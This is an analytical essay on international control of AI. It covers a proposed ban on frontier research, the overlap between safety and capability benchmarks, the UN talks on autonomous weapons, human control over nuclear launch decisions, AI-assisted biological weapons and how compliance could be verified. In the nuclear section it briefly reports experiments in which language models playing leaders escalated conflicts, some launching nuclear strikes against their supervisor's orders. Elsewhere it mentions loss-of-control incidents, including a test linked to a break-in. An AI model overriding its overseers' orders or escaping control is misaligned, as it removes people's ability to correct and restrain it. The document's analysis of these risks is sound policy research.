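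The injunction therefore delayed one article by some months. The overall effect of nuclear secrecy is harder to judge. The Soviet Union tested a bomb three years after the Act, with help from spies, but weaker programmes probably struggled without detailed engineering data. Material controls also supported secrecy, since a state that learned the design still needed plutonium or enriched uranium. In AI, by contrast, someone who learned a banned training method might already own all the chips it required.

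Cryptography is a closer parallel to AI because it consists of mathematics and software. Until 1996 the US government classed encryption as a defence article and used export rules to restrict its spread. Daniel Bernstein sued for the right to publish an encryption program. Appeals judges sided with him in 1999, but the court withdrew their opinion, and Scher concludes that the case is not strongly binding. By 1999 strong encryption was available worldwide. This history should worry supporters of a research ban, because the government had legal authority to restrict the software for years and still could not contain it.

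The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets US agencies bar patent applicants from disclosing or even using their inventions. About 6,000 such orders were in force in the early 2020s. Over the decades, agencies have placed hundreds on inventions in cryptography. But the orders apply only to people who seek patents. An AI researcher can post a new method online immediately, and a company can use one without telling anyone.

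In biology, scientists have sometimes restricted their own research. At a 1975 conference at Asilomar, California, they agreed on voluntary guidelines for combining DNA from different organisms, and ruled out some experiments with highly dangerous pathogens. Governments have mostly restricted research through funding. In 2014 the United States paused its funding of certain gain-of-function experiments, which can make a pathogen more transmissible or more harmful. Scher points out that the pause applied only to government money, though people often describe it as a pause on the research itself.

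The government lifted the pause in 2017 and introduced a review for proposed research that might create a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. Over about five years, only three or four projects reached that review. Perhaps few laboratories wanted to do such work, but critics suspected that the agencies referring proposals read the definition too narrowly. A broader policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered officials to replace it within 120 days and to suspend federally funded work that met the order's own definition of dangerous gain-of-function research. The deadline passed in September 2025 without a new policy.

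American officials have spent more than a decade trying to define one small class of dangerous experiments. Article VIII would have to define several much larger classes. The American government also pays for much of the work in that field and can withhold the money, but private companies fund most frontier AI research, so withholding public money would have less effect there.

### Can safety research be separated from capability research?

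Neither version of Article VIII exempts safety research by name. An exemption would not be simple to write, because some of the best-known safety work has also made models more capable. Bucknall and colleagues cite reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and further training makes highly rated answers more likely. The technique made models both better behaved and more useful. It would have been restricted research under the website version.

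The overlap also has a more general cause. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) observes that alignment difficulties may slow capability development, because developers can't make good use of an unsafe system for automated research. If so, solving an alignment problem would also remove an obstacle to more powerful AI.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tried to measure the overlap between safety and capability scores. They collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks and used a statistical method called principal component analysis to combine them. The method finds the weighting of the benchmarks along which the models differ most. If B is the table of standardised results, with one row for each model, and w is the set of weights, then

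capability score of model i = (B × w)ᵢ

This single score accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the results. The researchers then calculated how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched the ranking by capability score. A correlation of 100 per cent means the rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means that more capable models tended to score as less safe.

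| Safety measure | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | understanding long texts (used in research on supervising advanced AI) | 89% |
| ETHICS | recognising everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Human Jailbreaks | refusing harmful requests disguised by human-written prompts | −31% |
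| MACHIAVELLI | behaving ethically in text games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | not repeating the user's opinion back | −67% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

For comparison, the average correlation between the capability benchmarks was 67.5 per cent. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked general capability. A company could raise its scores on these benchmarks by training a bigger model and then advertise the result as progress on safety, a practice Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

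The study's result is useful for a treaty but incomplete. It shows that more capable models score better on many safety tests, but the Research Controls division would need to know whether a particular safety project makes models more capable. The study compared finished models and did not test that. It also left out transparency research because that field lacked established benchmarks, so it gives no figure for the interpretability tool.

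Its most useful finding for officials may be that verbal arguments were a poor guide to which benchmarks tracked capability. Two measures of calibration, meaning how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, show how easily one could go wrong. On the same test, the root-mean-square calibration error had a correlation with accuracy of 20 per cent, while the Brier score had one of 96 per cent. The reason is that

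Brier score = squared calibration error + refinement term

and the refinement term becomes small when a model is highly accurate. A laboratory could therefore report better "calibration" on the Brier score when its model had mainly become more accurate.

The models in that study are now old, and newer studies complicate its result. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models tend to use dangerous capabilities, found that this tendency is only weakly linked to general capability. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the most capable models tested and among the most likely to misbehave, while Claude 4 Sonnet was also very capable but much less likely to misbehave. This suggests that developers can improve a model's behaviour separately from its capability, although it doesn't show that every method of doing so leaves capability unchanged.

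In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models. In one of them, R-Judge, a model judges whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. The headline score had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but the share of harmless records that a model correctly recognised had a correlation of only 0.16. A program that answered "unsafe" every time would have beaten five of the 21 models on the headline score. The second correlation was 0.85 when they had tested only nine models, so the exact figures from Ren and colleagues' 26 models also deserve some caution.

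*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) distinguishes ordinary AI research, which shows what a system can do, from safety research, which has to show what nobody can make it do. On this view, a safety researcher learns less from a score of 99.9 per cent than from the 0.1 per cent of cases that failed. The distinction works well for testing, because a study can find new ways around a model's safeguards without improving the model. It works less well for training methods such as human feedback, which can reduce bad behaviour and improve performance at the same time.

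A workable exemption could therefore cover all testing, with new training methods judged case by case. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) proposes that papers on alignment include a short assessment of whether the technique would help malicious users, because a model that follows instructions more faithfully may also follow theirs. The division could ask for a similar statement on capability, with results from the same model before and after applying the method. This would not catch every side effect, but it would give officials more evidence than the project's title.

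### When AI agents do the research

Article VIII depends on people doing most of the research. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps only hundreds are critical to frontier development. A government could keep in touch with that many people through interviews and whistleblower channels. Scher adds that if humans no longer did most of the work, inspectors would have to find out whether anyone was running AI models to improve AI, which he considers a much harder problem.

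Agents can already do some research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports agents' work on ten known alignment failures, with 28 human researchers as the comparison. Public benchmarks or automated auditing tools could measure success on every task. The paper cautions that its results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

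That limitation may do little to slow the research that Article VIII forbids, because the search for more efficient training methods also has an automatic measure of success. An agent can train a small model, check its error and try again. Agents may therefore become good at this research sooner than at the open-ended safety research that the article's drafters want.

By a rough calculation, the sixteen H100 chips that an owner may keep unmonitored could run about 30 AI agents day and night. A model performs about two operations per weight for each token it produces, or 10¹² operations for a model with 500 billion weights. If each chip managed 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, the sixteen together would produce about 1,600 tokens a second, enough for each agent to write about 50. The agents' experiments would compete for the same chips, so the cluster would not replace a large laboratory,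 but it could run a research team that inspectors could not interview.

Agents would also make it harder to say who had broken the rules. Suppose a company tells its agents to lower its electricity bill, and one of them discovers a much cheaper way to train models. Nobody at the company intended to do banned research, and it may be weeks before anyone notices the discovery. The full proposal requires governments to set up secure channels for reporting and containing inadvertent discoveries, which would help once a person had recognised one. It does not specify whether a company must check its agents' work for such discoveries.

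The ban on teaching raises a similar question about existing models, which have learned from years of published AI research. A chatbot that explains how to improve a training method may be teaching it. Companies could filter such answers on their own services, but not from copies of open models that people have already downloaded.

If AI agents came to do most AI research, the parties could enforce Article VIII only by monitoring inference. Scher and colleagues expect this to be harder and more invasive than monitoring training.

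### Objections to a research ban

Many people would object to Article VIII on grounds of free inquiry, whatever its details. It would prevent a professor from teaching a banned method and a student from publishing one, even if neither meant any harm. Scher and colleagues answer that AI researchers are used to working without regulation, while other fields are heavily regulated, and that nobody may legally develop biological weapons. The comparison is not quite fair, because those prohibitions mostly concern weapons and dangerous materials, whereas a training method is an idea. Scher and colleagues' stronger argument is that a halt would fail without the restriction. Whether that justifies the restriction depends on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is.

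There is also a legal objection in the United States. Scher concedes that a default ban on publishing research looks unconstitutional at face value, and the courts never settled whether similar restrictions on nuclear secrets or encryption were constitutional. If a treaty depended on such a ban, an American court might therefore strike the ban down after other countries had already complied.

The vagueness of the categories matters more if penalties are severe, and Scher and colleagues say they may need to be. They suggest that parties could consider treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity. To address the vagueness, the Research Controls division would tell researchers on request where the boundaries lay. Scher and colleagues compare it to the US agency that makes everyday decisions about nuclear secrets. Advance rulings would help an established laboratory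 with lawyers, but a student would probably choose another topic rather than request a ruling.

This leads to the objection that the ban would discourage harmless and useful work. In their summary of the proposal, Scher and colleagues hope the restrictions can be narrow enough to have a negligible effect on fields outside AI. They accept that the restrictions may have to be somewhat broad within AI, a field that includes safety research.

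This would work against the proposal's own plan for ending the halt. One condition for ending it is that alignment researchers have solved problems successfully for years, so anything that discouraged them would prolong it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues for restraint because slower progress in capabilities gives researchers longer to study each generation of models. A research ban would provide that extra time, but it would help only if the researchers were free to use it. The website version provides for voluntary contributions to fund alignment and interpretability research, so such work is clearly meant to continue. An explicit exemption in Article VIII would protect it better.

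### Who may redraw the line

Any list of restricted research would soon need changes, so it matters who can make them. Under *Article III* from If Anyone Builds It, the agency's director-general submits the secretariat's proposed changes to an Executive Council of 15 states, including the five permanent members of the Security Council. If the council can't reach consensus within 24 hours, it decides by a majority of those voting. Ten members make a quorum, so six governments could be enough to outlaw a line of research everywhere, even if the United States and China both voted against it. The director-general's thirty-day emergency power over compute thresholds would also cover the research categories.

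Under the full proposal, the United States and China could each veto a change to the list of research categories. This is more realistic, since neither country is likely to let six others decide what its laboratories may study, but the list would stay the same whenever the two disagreed. Article VIII lets the technical body modify the categories through the process in Article III, but Article III's clause on ordinary changes omits Article VIII, probably by mistake.

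Biological and chemical arms control move much more slowly. The BWC has no list to revise, and its parties can agree on a new interpretation of Article I only by consensus at a review conference. Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention can amend its schedules, but they have rarely done so. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding Novichok agents in October 2018, seven months after the attack in Salisbury. Russia, which Britain held responsible for the attack, proposed its own additions. The parties adopted both proposals in November 2019, and the changes took effect in June 2020, twenty months after the first proposal. These were the first additions to the schedules since the treaty entered into force in 1997.

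The delay did little harm because the purpose test already covered Novichoks. No such rule would cover a new training method, apart from the disputed phrase "materially advance toward", and developers everywhere could be using the method within twenty months. Listing quickly therefore matters more for AI. But an emergency listing would also reveal which method was worth copying, and scientists could find that a month-old project had become a crime without a vote in any legislature.

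The split between controlled and banned research offers a partial solution. The treaty could let the director-general place a new method under monitoring immediately but require the council's approval for a ban. Monitoring would not stop anyone from publishing the method before the council decides, so the treaty would also need a short, renewable delay on publication. This delay would restrict speech, though much less than a permanent ban.

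## Rules on AI in weapons

If a treaty restricted only the military use of AI, laboratories would not need permission for training runs or research projects, and each government would mainly have to control its own army. The longest-running talks on military use concern lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. These talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its protocols restrict weapons such as mines, incendiary devices and blinding lasers.

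The talks cover autonomous weapons, which do not always rely on AI, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. The article adds that a drone whose pilot makes every decision by remote control is not autonomous. Military AI that summarises intelligence or plans supply routes is also outside the talks.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The parties argued for years about what an autonomous weapon is. Their expert group's draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described it as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that all 128 parties accepted a revised description in September 2026.

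The word "integrated" excludes AI models that run on a server, because they are not part of a weapon. A program that recommends targets to an officer, who then orders the strikes, is a decision-support tool and falls outside the definition, even if the officer approves hundreds of recommendations a day with little review.

According to an automatic transcript from the United Nations, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, stated for the record that under the new wording a system qualifies if it is capable of the listed tasks, regardless of its designers' purpose or its primary function. The group had considered and rejected proposals that relied on those two criteria. A manufacturer of autonomous weapons therefore could not avoid the definition by saying that it had built the system for something else. This is the opposite of the BWC's approach. It also differs from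 the CCW's own 1995 ban on blinding lasers, which applies only to lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness.

The definition excludes weapons aimed at a specific group of targets that people have chosen. A commander who picks out a particular column of vehicles and fires a guided weapon at it has selected the target. If the commander instead sets the weapon to attack any tank it finds in a valley, the weapon selects the target and the definition applies.

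### Who checks the target

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. In *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), a Lieber Institute piece on autonomous weapons, Exeter law professor Aurel Sari divides verification into gathering information, judging its reliability, deciding whether the target is lawful, and confirming that the object about to be hit is that target. If a person has chosen the target, people can do all of this before launch.

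An autonomous weapon makes part of the judgement about whether a target is lawful after people have launched it. The Israeli Harpy can circle over an area, detect radar signals, compare them with a stored library and dive on a match. People decide in advance that hostile air-defence radars are lawful targets and how close a match must be, but only the weapon confirms that a particular signal matches. Another Israeli weapon, the SPICE-250, learns the features of target types before a strike and searches for them in its camera image. It makes more of the judgement than the Harpy does, because visual features are only indirect evidence of the facts that make a target lawful.

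The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that people may not delegate legal determinations to machines. It says that before activating a weapon, users must be satisfied that every strike it might make will be lawful. Sari objects that there is no specific target to check at that point. He argues that if only humans may make the determination, no autonomous weapon could comply with the law, yet the ICRC wants to ban only some of them.

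Sari's objection is strong for a weapon that searches a town, but weaker for one that searches a stretch of sea with no civilian ships for an hour, since the operator can know beforehand that anything it finds will be military. The ICRC's proposed limits on target types, area and duration are meant to create conditions like those at sea.

Sari considers three alternatives. The weapon could hand control back to a person before it strikes, which would slow it down and defeat much of its purpose. It could make the remaining legal judgements itself, but weighing civilian harm against military advantage is widely thought to be beyond current systems. Or it could break off the attack whenever civilians or civilian property might be at risk. This would be the easiest option to build, but it would make the weapon less useful, and an army under pressure would be tempted to relax the restriction.

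### Banning some systems and regulating others

Most governments that want rules support a two-tier approach, banning some autonomous weapons and regulating the rest. The December 2025 draft would ban using systems that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or otherwise cannot comply with humanitarian law. It would also ban using a system if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires in the circumstances.

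All other autonomous weapons would need "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Among other things, states should limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. They should be able to switch the weapon off in time. A person should have to approve any significant change to the mission, including one that results from the system learning as it operates.

The first tier would add little to humanitarian law, which already forbids indiscriminate weapons and those that cause unnecessary suffering. The ICRC and Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, would go further and ban autonomous weapons that target people. That prohibition would be new and much clearer, since it is easier to establish that a weapon targets people than that nobody can anticipate its effects.

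The rule on unpredictable effects comes closest in the draft to addressing loss of control. It would forbid an army from launching a swarm of drones whose behaviour nobody could predict. But it covers only the use of weapons in an attack, so it would not apply to a research model that escaped its test environment.

The December draft also said that states "shall refrain" from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully. They could keep the minimum number necessary for training and for developing countermeasures, but would have to destroy them afterwards. This came closest to the BWC, and its exception for defensive work was tighter than the BWC's, which consists of the single word "protective".

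On 3 September 2026 the chair removed a paragraph on manufacture, explaining that some delegations rejected "shall" because it is treaty language, while "should" might weaken obligations that states already had. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Without such a paragraph, a state could build and store a weapon that it could never lawfully use.

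France later listed other matters that the agreed text leaves open, including legal reviews of modified weapons and limits on a system's ability to change its own mission parameters. These omissions are especially serious for AI because a software update can change which targets a weapon selects without changing its hardware.

### What governments wanted

The expert group's text was not a treaty, and the parties still had to decide what to do with it at their review conference in November 2026. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records the preparatory meeting in September where they set out their positions. Türkiye had stated its view on the last day of the expert group's session.

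| State | Preferred next step | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | negotiate a protocol | weapons are advancing fast, and national interpretations may diverge |
| Switzerland | negotiate, with a binding instrument as the aim | more discussion alone would not match the urgency |
| France | negotiate if others agree | several technical points still need expert work |
| United States | several more years of expert work | states must clarify how existing law applies |
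| India | more deliberation | rules should not impede research or stigmatise the technology |
| Russia | more discussion, no new restrictions | existing law is enough |
| Türkiye | a non-binding framework | the text should not become the basis for a treaty |
| China | a mandate acceptable to all | none |

Russia accepted human control in principle but wanted each state to decide what form it takes, which would leave little for a treaty to regulate. It also argued that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians, which is possible because machines do not panic or seek revenge. But that is a reason to allow the weapons that reduce harm, not to reject limits on the others.

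The Indian and Turkish statements suggest how countries might respond to a wider AI treaty. Türkiye insisted that nothing in the text should affect legitimate research or industry, or require anyone to share source code or training data. A country that objects to such provisions in non-binding rules on weapons is unlikely to let inspectors into its civilian laboratories.

China's brief statement left its position unclear. In 2018 it had said it favoured banning the use of fully autonomous weapons but not their development, which is the purest form of the option of restricting military use. Such a ban would let every major power keep building the weapons in case a rival used them first.

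### The November review conference

Supporters of a treaty were in the majority. In October, 163 states backed a call in a UN General Assembly committee to negotiate an instrument. More than 70 states, 66 of them CCW parties, had said they were ready to begin negotiations on the basis of the expert group's text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). But the CCW decides by consensus, so a single objection can block a proposal.

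Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations. The United States and Russia opposed binding rules, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*, published before the conference ended, reported that Russia also objected to observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, and that this pushed much of the discussion into informal meetings. It also reported that the United States asked for five years of negotiations and the ICRC asked for one.

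Early on 21 November the parties agreed to two more years of talks. The expert group will "elaborate" an instrument by 2028, because some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*. The group may also recommend whether the result should be a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a significant achievement. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and campaigners called the mandate watered down.

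Both reactions are fair. The group previously drafted elements for an instrument that might never exist, and now it has to draft the instrument itself. But the objectors gave up nothing, because any of them can still block a binding protocol in 2028.

The majority could instead write a treaty outside the CCW. Governments did this with landmines in 1997, after the CCW had produced only partial restrictions. More than 160 states joined, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out. In the winter of 2025–26 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states left the treaty, citing the threat from Russia. A treaty on autonomous weapons would likewise not bind the states most likely to use them at scale, and those states' neighbours would feel exposed. It could still make the weapons disreputable and discourage exports. South Africa wanted negotiations but warned against moving them out of the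 CCW.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

The great powers have found it easier to agree on nuclear weapons. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a political statement, and they announced no means of checking it. It also required them to give up little, because neither leader wanted to hand that decision to a machine.

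In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep humans in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions about nuclear use. The later Lima statement is narrower and covers only the decision itself. If an AI system wrongly reported incoming missiles and a president ordered a launch in response, the launch would not break the Lima promise, because a human would have made the decision.

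*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes an American programme to link the armed forces' sensors and commanders, with AI analysing the incoming information. One of the programme's five lines of effort is to bring nuclear command and communications into the same strategy. This could affect what a president sees in the few minutes available to decide on a launch, though it does not mean that software will recommend one.

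Fujimoto and Benz also cite experiments in which language models played military or political leaders. Rivera and colleagues (2024) tested five models, and all of them tended to escalate conflicts, occasionally to nuclear use. Xu and colleagues (2025) tested twelve newer models and found that some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders. Role-play with models that developers have since replaced is weak evidence about a real command system, but it is still a reason to want human control over the analysis as well as the orders based on it.

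Neither government appears to have withdrawn the Lima statement, but neither has turned it into detailed rules. In December 2024 the US Congress made it national policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. Even the narrower version of the understanding Scott Bessent described after the Shenzhen summit would cover nuclear weapons, since a launch is a "major military operation", though the Lima statement is still the clearer commitment.

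### Where weaponization begins

A rule on military use has to specify when ordinary AI becomes a weapon. A developer might train a model on military data, someone might build it into a weapon, and an army might then deploy and use it. Existing texts mostly apply near the end of this sequence.

| Text | Training on military data | Building the model into a weapon | Deployment and use |
|---|---|---|---|
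| CCW draft, December 2025 | allowed | states must refrain if the weapon has no lawful use | banned or regulated |
| CCW text, September 2026 | allowed | paragraph on manufacture removed | banned or regulated |
| Lima statement, 2024 | allowed | allowed | a human must decide on nuclear use |
| BWC Article I | allowed | the biological weapon is banned, with or without AI | banned by implication |
| Illustrative clause modelled on the BWC | banned without a peaceful justification | disputed | banned without a peaceful justification |

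The CCW texts add legal reviews, in which a state checks during development whether it could lawfully use a new weapon. However, each state conducts its own reviews and need not publish the results.

Suppose a company trains an image-recognition model on drone footage of armoured vehicles. Neither CCW text restricts this. An army then installs the model in a drone, where it draws a box around each vehicle and a pilot decides whether to fire. The drone is still not an autonomous weapon. If an update then allows the drone itself to attack whatever it has boxed, it meets the definition, apparently even if the army keeps that function switched off, because the definition depends on what the system can do.

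Meeting the definition has few consequences until somebody uses the drone. The army could test the function, install it in thousands of drones and wait. It would then need only to change a setting, whereas a state that stockpiles enriched uranium under the NPT may still need months to build a bomb.

Drawing the line at training would prevent that, but it would also prohibit much harmless work, such as training models to find landmines or wounded soldiers, which also requires military data. It would not cover models that learn to recognise vehicles from commercial satellite pictures. Integration is a better place to draw the line because it gives a general ability a specific military function. The deleted paragraph on manufacture would have drawn the line there, but only for weapons that can never be used lawfully.

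### Biological weapons made with AI

Biological weapons need no new rule on AI, since Article I of the BWC bans them however they are designed. US researchers have already used AI to design new viruses that attack bacteria such as *E. coli*, James Lewis notes in an article for CEPA. Those viruses are lawful, but a virus that a state designed the same way and made for war would not be.

Article I probably does not cover the model itself, since software is not a biological agent. Article III forbids parties to assist any state, group of states or international organisation in acquiring biological weapons. A government that knowingly supplied a model to another country's weapons programme would probably violate it. But Article III does not mention terrorist groups, and publishing a general-purpose model is not clearly assistance to anyone in particular.

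Article IV is more promising, because it requires each party to take "any necessary measures" to prevent the development of biological weapons on its territory. A government could reasonably conclude that this includes making developers test their models and install safeguards, but the treaty would not settle the matter if another government disagreed.

How much a model helps is also uncertain. In a randomized trial run by the research group Active Site in the summer of 2025 and published in 2026, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that resembled parts of a process for making a virus. One group could use AI models and the internet, while the other had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core set of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The difference on this main outcome was not significant.

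So few people succeeded in either group that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The group with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. A later analysis of the pooled results estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean that AI hindered people, to 2.62. The trial used models from mid-2025 and provides no evidence about trained biologists. No comparable trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared.

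Developers have since become more worried. In June 2026 Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 stated that Mythos 5, without its safeguards, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but the company judged that the model had not reached its threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. The uplift finding does not contradict the trial, because a well-resourced team already has the laboratory skills that the novices lacked. However, this is the company's assessment of its own product, and outsiders cannot easily repeat the tests. The evidence is stronger for taking precautions with the most capable models than for claiming that anyone with a chatbot can now make a weapon.

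### Amending existing treaties

Lewis thinks the world may never need a separate AI treaty. He argues that AI is not a weapon, though it can improve existing weapons and perhaps create new ones. In his view, governments can best deal with that by amending the non-proliferation agreements they already have.

He also doubts that a new agreement is achievable. Governments would first have to see the danger in the same way, as American and Soviet leaders did after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and then agree that it needed a joint response. He would keep the number of participants small, because each additional one makes agreement harder, and would not let companies negotiate as the equals of states. He considers even a modest step unlikely, such as a political commitment by the Chinese, Russian and American leaders not to use AI in research on advanced biological weapons.

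Part of this argument is persuasive. The existing treaties already have members and settled prohibitions, and the chemical treaty also has inspectors. Negotiators who started again would have to reopen arguments that took years to settle. The BWC would not need an amendment. Its parties already agree that Article I covers new techniques, so at the 2027 review conference they would only have to declare that Article IV requires governments to control models that could help make biological weapons. The declaration would need consensus but not ratification.

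Amending existing treaties works less well in areas that no treaty covers. No arms control treaty limits the tools used in cyberattacks, where AI has done some of its clearest damage so far. The CCW could add a protocol on autonomous weapons, but its parties failed to agree to negotiate one at their recent review conference. If the great powers won't accept new restrictions in an existing forum, their unwillingness is a bigger obstacle than the choice of forum.

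More fundamentally, none of these treaties covers loss of control. They regulate weapons, the materials for making them and the conduct of states at war. Even if parties amended every existing non-proliferation agreement to mention AI-assisted weapons, the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in would not breach any of them.

Lewis could answer that governments do not yet share a perception of that danger, so his first condition for an agreement is not met. He may be right, but that only shows that a treaty on loss of control would be hard to obtain. Amending the BWC would not substitute for such a treaty.

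## Telling civilian from military AI and checking compliance

A government that accepted limits on AI would want to know whether its rivals were keeping them too. Its ability to find out would depend partly on the technology. In 2023 the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe published a theory of why states control some dual-use technologies and not others. Their theory implies that attempts to control military AI will fail.

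### Detection and disclosure

Arms inspectors have to see enough to catch a violation, but what they see may also help a rival plan an attack or copy an industrial process. Vaynman and Volpe trace this tension to two properties of a technology. CISAC's *Dual Use Deception* (2024), the announcement of a talk they gave at Stanford, summarises these properties.

Distinguishability is how easily outsiders can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. The harder this is, the more inspectors must see to check compliance. Warships carry heavy guns and armour that merchant ships lack, so a foreign intelligence service can count them without going aboard. A technology is harder to distinguish if armies and companies make it the same way or deploy it in similar places, or if an army can quickly convert the civilian version.

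Integration, or how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology, determines how much an inspection reveals beyond compliance. If states banned armed drones and sent inspectors to civilian drone factories, the inspectors would also learn about power systems the maker uses in other products and how many drones the country could build in a war. By contrast, inspectors at a nuclear plant learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft.

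Vaynman and Volpe tested the theory on 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves. Some changed category over time, so they had 29 episodes to study.

| Type of technology | Prediction | Episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish, narrowly used | few obstacles to agreement | 2 | long-range rockets since 1970 |
| Easy to distinguish, widely used | inspections would reveal too much, but states can limit them or do without | 16 | warships |
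| Hard to distinguish, narrowly used | states need intrusive inspections and can tolerate them | 6 | nuclear technology |
| Hard to distinguish, widely used | a "dead zone" where agreements fail | 5 | cyber weapons |

### How well the theory fits

The most persuasive cases are technologies whose military and civilian versions were hard to tell apart at one time and easier at another. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans asked to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the Soviets were putting missiles in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known pads. The Americans stopped demanding inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits.

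A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and by the 1970s both the United States and the Soviet Union were building such craft. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. The Soviets wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons, and the Americans could not find a way to prove it was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections might create an unacceptable risk by disclosing information.

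Civilian nuclear technology is hard to distinguish from military nuclear technology, but nuclear technology has few uses, so inspecting it reveals little about the rest of a state's military. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets from their nuclear plants, but they did not mention any risk to their armed forces. This limited exposure helps explain why so many states accepted IAEA accounting of their nuclear material.

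Vaynman and Volpe classify biotechnology as narrowly used until 1953, when the revolution in molecular biology began, and as widely used since. Modern biotechnology therefore belongs in the dead zone, where the BWC is the only agreement. They count the BWC as support for their theory because it has such serious verification problems. That reading is a little generous, since 189 states did reach an agreement where the theory predicts failure. The history better fits the narrower claim that states can agree to ban something in the dead zone but struggle to check compliance, as they found when the BWC protocol collapsed.

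Vaynman and Volpe's data cover only weapons and the platforms that carry them. They excluded technologies that merely support or improve weapons, arguing that states have had little reason to limit such technologies. Much military AI falls into this excluded group, so their forecast for AI extends the theory beyond the cases they tested. The dead zone contains only five episodes, and one of them is motor vehicles, which probably few governments ever wanted to ban. Vaynman and Volpe add that technology alone does not determine outcomes.

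They are pessimistic because they expect military AI to look like civilian AI, with any clue to its purpose hidden in the software. Inspectors would need access to the system's inner workings, and governments would refuse because similar software runs in their other weapons and their companies' products.

They therefore advise governments to regulate behaviour, such as attacks, rather than capabilities. Other states can often observe an attack's effects without inspecting anyone's software. They acknowledge that states can then respond only after the damage is done. That might be tolerable for a cyberattack on a port, but this approach offers little protection against loss of control over AI if the first serious failure could be irreversible.

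According to CISAC, by 2024 they had also suggested a middle course, which was to study how AI changes existing weapon platforms rather than try to control AI models. They thought this might be more productive because governments have a better chance of controlling the platforms.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

Two products Anthropic released on 1 September 2026 show how hard AI models are to tell apart. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Fable is for general use, and its safeguards block certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards in these fields, and Anthropic offers it only to people and organisations it has vetted. eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) reported that only certain US organisations had access to Mythos at launch.

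The previous pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, also shared one underlying model. Anthropic said it would work with the US government to deploy Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards, so an inspector could not tell them apart by examining the weights or the training run. Turning Fable into Mythos means changing those safeguards, which takes far less time than turning a stock of enriched uranium into a bomb. The remaining evidence is the company's records of who has access to which version and on what terms, but a government that used the less restricted version for intelligence work would be very unlikely to let a rival read them.

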